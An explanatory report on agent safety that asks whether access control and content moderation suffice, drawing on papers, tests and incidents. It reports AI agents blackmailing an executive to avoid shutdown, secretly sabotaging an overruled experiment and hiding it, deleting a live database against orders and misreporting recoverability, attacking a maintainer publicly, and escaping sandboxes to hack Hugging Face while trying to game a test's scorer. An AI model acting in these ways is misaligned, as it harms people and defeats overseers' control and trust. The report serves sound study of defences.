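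Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty, meaning that it applies to the whole set of runs a system could produce. For example, checking that the average response time over all runs is under a second requires looking at more than one run, because the average could stay under a second even if a few runs were very slow. If the limit instead applies to the average within each run, each run can be checked separately. Every information flow rule they examined was a hyperproperty, although they note that information flow has no universally accepted definition.

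For agents, this means a monitor has to enforce a stricter rule. It could block any answer to the project manager once the agent has opened the budget, which would certainly protect Dana. CaMeL's data tracking is a more refined version of this approach. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also prohibit harmless runs. The theory therefore shows that protecting information means losing some work, but not how much.

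Some methods get round the limit by analysing a program's code before it runs, which can cover all its possible runs at once. This is harder with agents because, as Zhou and Zhang explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a conventional system's code fixes its sequence of calls, while an agent decides the sequence as it runs.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. Commands can check and change this table, for example when a file's owner lets someone else read it. They asked whether some sequence of commands could ever give a particular right to someone who didn't already have it, and proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system.

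The result is relevant to agents that can share files, create other agents or pass on their access. But Harrison and colleagues stress that the question can still be answered for a particular system, or even for whole classes of systems. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, though they admit that such systems aren't very realistic. A company can also avoid the difficulty by not letting its agents change permissions.

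None of this helps Dana, because the agent worked out her salary without acquiring a right to the HR system, and the table of permissions was the same afterward.

### Rules that depend on history

Security engineers have been writing rules about sequences for decades. The best known is the Chinese Wall, which Brewer and Nash formalised from a practice in financial firms in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). It is meant to stop analysts from using inside knowledge of one company to advise its competitor. The system groups competing companies and lets each analyst open the files of only one company per group. An analyst can start with any company, but after opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst can no longer open Oil Company B's, but can still open a bank's.

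Separation of duty requires one party to propose a sensitive action and another to approve it. The Clark–Wilson model, which comes from commercial data processing, controls which programs a person may use on which data. For example, someone might be able to run a payroll program but not open the payroll file in a spreadsheet.

Each of these could protect Dana's salary to some extent, and so could a simple limit on how many letters the agent opens:

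| Rule | Effect on the salary inference | Ordinary work it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Wall between budgets and offer letters | An agent that has opened one kind can't open the other | Checking that a new offer matches the team's pay and fits its budget |
| Budget plus at most four letters | Two salaries remain unknown | Reconciling the whole team's letters with the total |
| Clark–Wilson: the agent can only run a program that checks whether a proposed salary fits the budget | The agent never sees the total | Finding a mistake in the budget |
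| Separation of duty: someone else approves each answer | Works if the approver notices the inferred salary | Every answer takes longer |

The Chinese Wall is the most reliable against the original inference because it works whichever document the agent opens first. If none of the company's agents needs both kinds of document, the rule blocks almost no useful work, and Dana's case is not a counterexample to the reduction claim. But an agent that helps the finance team with hiring needs both, so the rule would block its work. Brewer and Nash describe the same problem for financial firms, where an analyst can never compare two oil companies, and a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group of competitors. Extra agents cost much less than extra analysts, but no number of separate agents can make a comparison that the rule forbids each of them to make.

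The wall also doesn't help with the March and April totals. Both are budget figures, so they are on the same side of it.

The limit on letters only makes the agent's estimate less precise. Suppose it can't open the letter for the person who earns $104,000. It can still calculate that this person and Dana earn $229,000 between them. If a public job advertisement lists a salary range of $100,000 to $110,000 for that person's job, Dana must earn between $119,000 and $129,000.

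Brewer and Nash didn't try to solve this part of the problem. They let analysts compare companies using disguised data, and assumed that nobody could figure out which company it came from. Differential privacy, a more modern option, adds random noise to published figures. Enough noise in the monthly totals would hide Dana's salary, but a finance team needs exact totals. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that differential privacy works well over a series of releases, but that nobody has worked out how to combine it with access control across the steps of an agent's task.

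It also matters whose history the system records. Brewer and Nash warn that the wall must apply to the person. If the system kept a separate record for each program, a person could open one company's files with one program and its competitor's with another. Lee's proposal to start a fresh copy of the agent for each task has this weakness, because each copy starts with an empty record. A company would have to keep the record for the project manager instead. But then a budget that one agent opened in January might still prevent another from reading offer letters in June, when the manager is hiring.

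### Putting these rules into agents

Several systems from 2026 apply such rules to agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that records the types of action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The paper proves that if every bad outcome requires a forbidden pair of actions, no sequence of permitted actions can cause one.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) expresses rules about past events in Datalog, a logic language in which every check is certain to finish, usually quickly. This doesn't conflict with the 1976 result, because checking whether the next step would break a rule is much easier than working out whether any future sequence of steps could leak a right.

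*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, is less favorable to the older models. It describes the Chinese Wall as specific to finance, though easy to add, and Clark–Wilson as overengineered for assistants that people use through chat. But it borrows from Clark–Wilson for a feature that lets users roll back an agent's actions.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how well one of these traditions works. In Jing's design, a planner proposes each action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. Each approval is valid only once and covers the exact contents of the file that will run, so an agent can't get approval for one thing and then run another.

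On a set of 313 test cases, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%. Without the sandbox, the figure was 30.8%. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If the software works as intended, the single-use approvals completely prevent one kind of harmful sequence. But Jing's gate checks proposed actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent from opening six permitted documents.

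### Judging single steps and whole sessions

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) compared monitors that judge each step separately with one that keeps a running record. They ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, such as sharing a summary of customer feedback with the team. In that task, the agent might take reasonable steps like searching customer records, reading emails and saving notes, but then send the team raw customer data along with the summary.

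Their running record tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two never go down, because an agent that has read a password can't unread it. The monitor then uses earlier runs of the same kind of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation, the results were:

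| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules applied to each step | 45% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku, shown one step at a time | 53% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku, also shown the three most recent actions | 58% | 47% |
| Running record | 95% | 12% |

The running record's much better result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps with fixed rules about the same three quantities that the monitor tracks. The rules couldn't inspect the text of an email, so they could count a properly anonymised summary as a leak. Some of Claude Haiku's apparent misses may therefore have been correct judgements.

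The monitor was also given the kind of task, which was a strong predictor of violations by itself. All of the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 3% or 4% of the runs for the other two kinds of task. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without monitoring the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. The experiment is decent evidence that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but it provides little evidence about the value of tracking an agent's past actions.

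Other studies show more clearly that harmless steps can combine to cause harm. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an attack that split requests into individually harmless subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. It also cites research in which agents used permitted web searches to identify people from anonymised interviews.

*MosaicLeaks* (2026) found the problem in agents that nobody had attacked. Each agent had to answer questions using both a company's private documents and the public web. Someone who could see all of an agent's searches could infer private information about the company, even if no single search revealed much. Six open-weight models frequently leaked information this way, and training an agent only to succeed at its task made the leaks worse.

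Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file would stop these leaks if it counted a web search as sending. But it would then also stop an agent from searching the web for things it had read about in the company's documents, and companies often give an agent access to both so that it can do this.

### Sequences spread over several agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which makes a harmful sequence harder to see. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the job to two other agents and gives each permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two.

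A shared count solves this problem. Each agent must reserve part of the limit before it buys anything, and the system checks and records the reservation in an indivisible step so that the two agents can't both reserve the last item. Distributed systems have long worked this way. Retries are harder to handle. When an ordinary program gets no reply to an order, it can resend the order with the same identifier, and the shop recognises the duplicate. An agent might instead split the order in two or try another tool, so the identifiers no longer match.

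Information can also move between agents. If one agent reads the budget and saves notes in a shared folder, a second agent with access to the offer letters can read the notes and do the subtraction. Brewer and Nash foresaw this problem with human analysts. Under their rule for writing, anyone who can read one company's undisguised data can't write to another company's files. The budget agent could then save its notes only among the budget files, which the hiring agent can't open.

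Enforcing a rule like this requires tracking work as it passes from one agent to the next. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes judging each action by its content, its destination, and the history of the whole session, including what other agents have read.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) suggests looking for dangerous arrangements of agents before deploying them. Parisel's "least autonomy" extends least privilege to what an agent could reach through other agents it can influence. The method links two agents if their combined access spans enough of the company and they can either exchange messages or one can write something the other reads. This would be a sensible way to decide which agents to separate, but Parisel offers a formal model, not an experiment. A link also shows only that influence is possible, so a company whose agents all use the same message channel could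 have a very long list of links to review.

Sometimes nobody can see the whole sequence. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) considers agents that belong to different organisations, each with a policy against disclosing individual salaries. One agent reveals the highest salary in a department, and another reveals who earns it. Together the two answers disclose an individual salary, though neither does so alone. Neither organisation has a record of both answers, so a monitor at either one can't enforce a rule about the sequence.

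*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested how well agents can protect information split up in this way. One agent might know customers' names, another their purchases, and a third their insurance claims. Together, their answers could reveal that a particular man is monitoring himself for an undiagnosed heart problem. In 119 scenarios, an agent questioned the others to combine their answers, sometimes for a harmful purpose and sometimes for a legitimate one.

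| How the agents decided whether to answer | Sensitive questions refused | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned about the question by itself | 31–39% (two of three models) | 64–76% |
| Each also considered earlier questions and guessed what the questioner wanted | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| They shared their histories, and any one of them could refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Patil and colleagues gave the questioning agent a correct plan for combining the answers, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. The comparison between defences is more useful. Agents that shared their histories refused nearly as many sensitive questions as the suspicious agents did, and more of the legitimate work succeeded. This fits the idea that an agent with more information doesn't have to be so suspicious, although the voting may also have helped. But in all three cases a language model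 decided whether to answer, so the reduction claim can't rely on this defence.

Separation of duty may not work when there are several agents. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a person can't approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Jing didn't test agents that collude.

### Naming the combination in advance

The proof in *Bounded Agents* assumes that the list of forbidden combinations is complete, but even a list with one entry can be hard to get right. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if someone has identified every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In Claude Code, for example, people missed the ping command, which carried secret keys out.

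Dana's salary could be inferred from six documents. A shared drive with 200 files has more than 82 billion combinations of six, too many for anyone to check individually. An administrator can instead write a manageable list of rules about kinds of document, but those rules then apply to every combination of budgets and offer letters, including the many that reveal nothing.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lists the sequences an agent is expected to follow, so nobody has to think of every bad combination. An email agent normally reads a message before forwarding it, but has little reason to forward a message and then delete it. The paper acknowledges that this approach could make the agent much less flexible, so a language model compares unresolved cases with what the user asked for. For an agent that works on hiring, though, opening a budget and then some offer letters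 would be a normal sequence.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) relies on the model even more. It condenses the trajectory so far into a signal that guides the agent's own model in choosing the next action. This could catch harmful combinations of steps that nobody has listed, but only if the model's judgement is good.

These difficulties are a serious problem for the claim that permissions are sufficient, at least for agents with broad access to documents. They are much weaker evidence that agent safety needs new concepts, because database researchers were studying this kind of inference, and financial firms were using information barriers to guard against conflicts of interest, long before language models became a safety concern.

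Agents add the problem that nobody decides their steps in advance. Zhou and Zhang note that a user usually specifies only a goal, and that different ways of reaching it can require access to different things. Suppose the company responds by forbidding any agent to combine a team's budget with its offer letters. The project manager asks again what each person costs, and the monitor correctly stops the agent from opening the letters. The agent then finds two documents that the new rule doesn't mention. A pension schedule lists Dana's contribution as $6,250 a year, and the staff handbook sets contributions at 5% of salary, so the agent can work out that Dana earns $125,000.

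## What if an agent misuses access it was properly given?

The agent that worked out Dana's salary had to combine several documents. An agent can also do harm with a single ordinary permission, such as the right to delete email, even if nobody has attacked it or stolen a password. Access control doesn't prevent this because it only blocks requests that break an access rule, and the agent's request breaks none.

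An agent can cause harm while staying within its permissions for at least three reasons. It may misread what the user wanted. It may be unreliable, handling the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next. Or it may understand what the user wants but pursue a goal by means the user would reject. Asking the user can clear up a misreading, but an unreliable agent may not recognise when it needs to ask, and an agent working against the user may avoid asking.

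### Misread instructions

In its comment to NIST, Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. Suppose 600 emails arrived last month, the person has sent 900 over the years, and 40 are in both groups. The user wants to delete 40 emails, but the agent deletes 600 + 900 − 40 = 1,460. The agent's reading fits the wording of the request better, so a human assistant could easily make the same mistake.

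An access rule can limit the damage here without anyone having to interpret the sentence. If the agent can move emails to the bin but can't empty it, the user can get them back. A rule could also require approval for deleting more than 100 emails at once. A permission prompt would probably work in this case, because the user would see the number 1,460 and realize that something was wrong.

In Anthropic's other, harder example, an agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation. Whoever withheld email access may have wanted to stop the agent from writing to people, but only blocked one way of doing it. But if the user asked the agent to warn a colleague that a meeting might move, the invitation is a sensible place to put the warning. Anthropic points out that whether such a workaround is resourceful or unwanted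 often depends on context the agent can't see.

The person writing the access rules usually can't see that context either. A rule could let the agent change a meeting's time but not its description. The agent then couldn't add an agenda, and it could still put a short message in the title.

### The same request, different results

An agent can also fully understand a request but handle it differently each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 15 models. The group summarised an early version of the study, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, in a letter to NIST, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Two members of the group, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

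Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the requests, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail about a fifth of the time.

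They used twelve measures, in four groups:

| Property | What they measured | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Outcomes varied in all models, and larger models were often less consistent |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with failed tools, new data formats and reworded requests | Most coped with failures and new formats, but rewording still caused many to fail |
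| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success | Average confidence became more accurate, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules of the task, and how serious the results are | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

For a task with success rate p, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because a company can plan around a task the agent always fails. Four successes out of five give a score of 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04.

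In the letter's example, an airline agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Some of those decisions must be wrong. But an access rule that checks the agent, the refund tool and the ticket gets the same inputs in all five runs, so it has to allow all five refunds or block them all.

The airline could write its refund policy in code and let the agent refund only tickets whose fare conditions allow it. That would be a good rule and would settle many requests. But companies also want agents to handle requests that fare conditions don't settle, such as one from a passenger who sends a hospital letter and asks for an exception. To handle these, the agent needs the power to approve or refuse a refund, and the airline has to rely on the agent's judgement.

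Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the most serious kind of harm in one task out of a hundred would score 0.99 on safety.

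Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and a language model judged the safety violations. The study also doesn't cover the successors to its newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, the results support the letter's claim that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". The letter estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and says no agent was close to that in March 2026.

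### Blackmail with an ordinary email account

The best-known evidence on goal pursuit is Anthropic's 2025 experiment on what it calls agentic misalignment. Researchers gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and replace it. In a message quoted by Lawfare, Claude wrote to him, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

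Fortune (2025) gives these blackmail rates for five leading models:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Critics have reason to call the experiment contrived. The researchers supplied a secret, a deadline and a single person to threaten. In some versions, the emails suggested that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, which made honest persuasion look hopeless. Few offices combine all of these conditions, so 96% is not an estimate of how often agents blackmail people. But the experiment shows that models from several companies would use ordinary email access for blackmail under enough pressure, and a company can't count on its agents never facing it.

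Later models do much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. In an outside replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that models clearly refused to leak confidential files to a competitor and mostly refused or hedged in the blackmail scenario.

It is unclear how well these results predict behaviour outside the test. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, says the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real case. The scenarios are also public now, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less familiar ones.

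*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) includes a new scenario in which an agent helps run experiments at an AI company. The agent has objected to one experiment, and the project lead has overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment while presenting it as legitimate. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. More often, models blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

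In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions about it. It then wrote that it "actively hid" its actions "to avoid detection". A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but this one matches what Gemini did, and the behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures, and they adjusted this one using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their figures therefore don't show how the models rank or how often this happens in practice. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12, so suspecting a test doesn't reliably make a model behave well.

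### Three incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by instructing an AI agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, on the ninth day the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered it himself.

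The Stack is sceptical about how serious this was. It describes the app as a pet project, notes that Lemkin never published his full prompts, and points out that Replit's documentation explained how to restore a database. Even if Lemkin was careless, the agent still used its access to do something he had repeatedly told it not to do.

The safety researcher in Yan's account was Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026, she asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that gives agents broad access to a user's accounts. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the agent's history to fit the model's limit, and the condensed version left out her instruction. The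 agent began deleting emails, and her messages telling it to stop had no effect, so she ran to the computer to stop it there.

The third incident, in the same month, also involved OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and he had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

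Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's anonymous operator later came forward and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before the agent published it. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right, but none to attack anyone.

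Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. His main evidence that the agent acted on its own is that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. If the operator did direct the attack, this was a person misusing a tool, not an agent misusing access it was properly given.

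In *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development, presents both February incidents as proof that rogue AI already exists. "Rogue" is a reasonable description of the attack on Shambaugh if the agent acted alone, but it fits the deletions in Yue's inbox less well. She attributes them to a lost instruction, and an agent can't defy an instruction that is no longer in its prompt. It is harder to explain why her later messages didn't stop the agent, but the reason may be only that the harness had no working stop button.

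### Did these agents simply have too much access?

People who defend the reduction claim can reply that these agents should never have had the access they misused. The three questions from the start of this report test that reply:

| Case | Did the access rules permit the step? | Could a rule have stopped it and left the task possible? | Would a content classifier have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
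| Too many emails deleted | Yes | Yes: the agent can bin emails but not erase them | No |
| Message in a calendar invitation | Yes | Only by also blocking useful notes | No |
| Inconsistent refunds | Yes | For fixed conditions, but not for exceptions | No |
| Blackmail | Yes | Yes if the agent only sorts email; no if it must write to staff | Probably |
| Secretly altered experiment | Yes | Some methods, but the agent's job is to edit the code | No |
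| Replit database | Yes | Yes: no access to live data | No |
| Yue's inbox | Yes | Yes: read-only access until she approves | No |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Yes | For the blog, but not for comments on code | Perhaps |

The reply is correct for the Replit database. The agent was developing an app and testing it on the same database that held the live records. Keeping development and live databases separate is standard practice, so seeing the need for it didn't require hindsight. Replit began separating them automatically within days, and according to its documentation, the agent's sessions now use the development database.

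It is also correct for Yue's inbox. An agent that only has to suggest deletions needs only read access to email. Once she had approved a list, software could have let the agent delete only the messages on it. Yue and Lemkin both put their most important rule in the prompt, which the agent could disobey. These two incidents are good evidence for the weak version of the claim, but they are not evidence against the strong one.

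The attack on Shambaugh is different because the operator had taken some of the usual precautions. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. But the sandbox was meant to protect the operator, and it didn't stop the agent from harming Shambaugh, who was a stranger to the operator.

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog argued that if software had required approval for each post, the attack would have stayed in a queue as a draft. It would have stayed there until the operator checked the queue, but this operator usually answered the agent's questions about comments with some version of "you respond, dont ask me", and might well have approved the post unread. Having the agent write its updates in a private log would have been safer, but programmers discuss proposed changes in public comments, and an agent that can comment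 on a change can also insult the person who rejected it.

A content classifier might have caught the post, since it was a personal attack. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such posts when asked on their websites. But a classifier can't easily tell a defamatory post from fair criticism of a maintainer without knowing what happened, and roughly a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

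The blackmail experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests against the claim that agent safety reduces to content moderation and access control. The email to Kyle contains an explicit threat, which moderation classifiers are designed to detect, so a company that screened its agent's outgoing email would probably have stopped it. A subtler message that mentioned the affair and the shutdown without connecting them would be more likely to get through.

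The altered experiment is a much better counterexample. Changing code and files was the agent's job, and nothing it changed contained objectionable text. A stricter rule could have protected the approved files, but Gemini used several methods across its runs, including rewriting code it was supposed to work on. The project lead did learn of the change by asking questions. Reviewing the work is a sensible safeguard, but it is neither access control nor content moderation.

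Dania Durnas, a writer at a security company whom Shambaugh quotes, argues that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". That is too strong for Yue's agent, which could have safely suggested deletions with read-only access. The claim is closer to the truth for an agent that grants exceptions to a refund policy or deals with strangers in public, because its owner wants it to make the very decisions that can do harm.

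### What keeps trusted people honest

Employers have the same problem with insiders such as dishonest bookkeepers, and sensible firms don't rely on access rules alone. They also try to hire honest people, give them reasons to stay, and dismiss or prosecute those who steal.

Punishment works on people largely because they expect it. An operator can prevent further harm by switching off an agent that misbehaves, but there is little evidence that the prospect of being switched off restrains the agent beforehand. In the blackmail experiment, the planned shutdown contributed to the misconduct.

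The law can instead punish the people responsible for the agent. The Princeton University letter cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. That gives a company a good reason to supervise its agents, if someone can find the company. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and had switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all depend on people being able to trace an action to someone. He wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable.

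This leaves character, where developers have an advantage over employers because they can train a model to behave differently rather than only choose among applicants. Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mostly to a gap in its training. Nearly all the training meant to make the Claude 4 models behave well consisted of ordinary chat without tools.

To reduce misconduct, Anthropic first trained a model on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in its tests. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. This result is more encouraging because the advice looked nothing like the tests, so the model is less likely to have learned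 only how to pass them.

None of this is access control or content moderation. Security engineers have no established equivalent, since vetting selects honest staff but doesn't make staff honest. So although untrustworthy insiders are an old problem, at least one of the remedies for agents is new, and it is still unfinished. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

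Misjudging a model's character does more harm when the model is copied. In a firm with fifty human bookkeepers, a dishonest one has to worry about being caught by the other forty-nine. If the firm instead runs fifty copies of one model, they all share the same character, so whatever leads one copy to make a bad payment may also lead the copy checking that payment to approve it.

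## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show?

In July 2026, about 700 agents, nearly all of them copies of one OpenAI model, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test of hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon reported smaller incidents from their own tests.

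People disagree about whether the 2026 break-ins show bad security or badly behaved models. Better access control would fix the security but not the models' behavior.

### A blocked spreadsheet

OpenAI runs many of its training tasks and tests in sandboxes without internet access. In spring 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still install software through a package service, a server inside OpenAI that fetched software from the internet for them. Many agents logged in to it with the same credentials.

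The trouble started on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked the package service to get online. The attack failed, but the agent left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a protein database it was missing. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. The shared credentials allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit a software flaw to do this.

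By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who later handled the incident didn't know about the message board. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their traffic crashed the service. OpenAI then revoked their credentials, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.

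### Six days in July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
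| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | They gain control of more servers; many agents stop running, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
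| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have taken control of one of its own research clusters |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with the public models or datasets it hosts.

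The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For this investigation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

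### Why did the agents attack?

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would reveal how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

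The two motives overlapped heavily. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. These counts are rough because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts. That model had also taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.

There is better evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A third hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, which the other agent had no authority to give.

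Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. A search found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did so. The example of the fifty copies of one bookkeeper raises the same concern.

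### When the internet was already open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest in April, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September.

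These agents didn't have to escape from anything, because a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had left the internet open. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The only safeguard left on Anthropic's side was the model's judgement about whether its target was real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company as saying that a model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted in only the most recent of the first three incidents.

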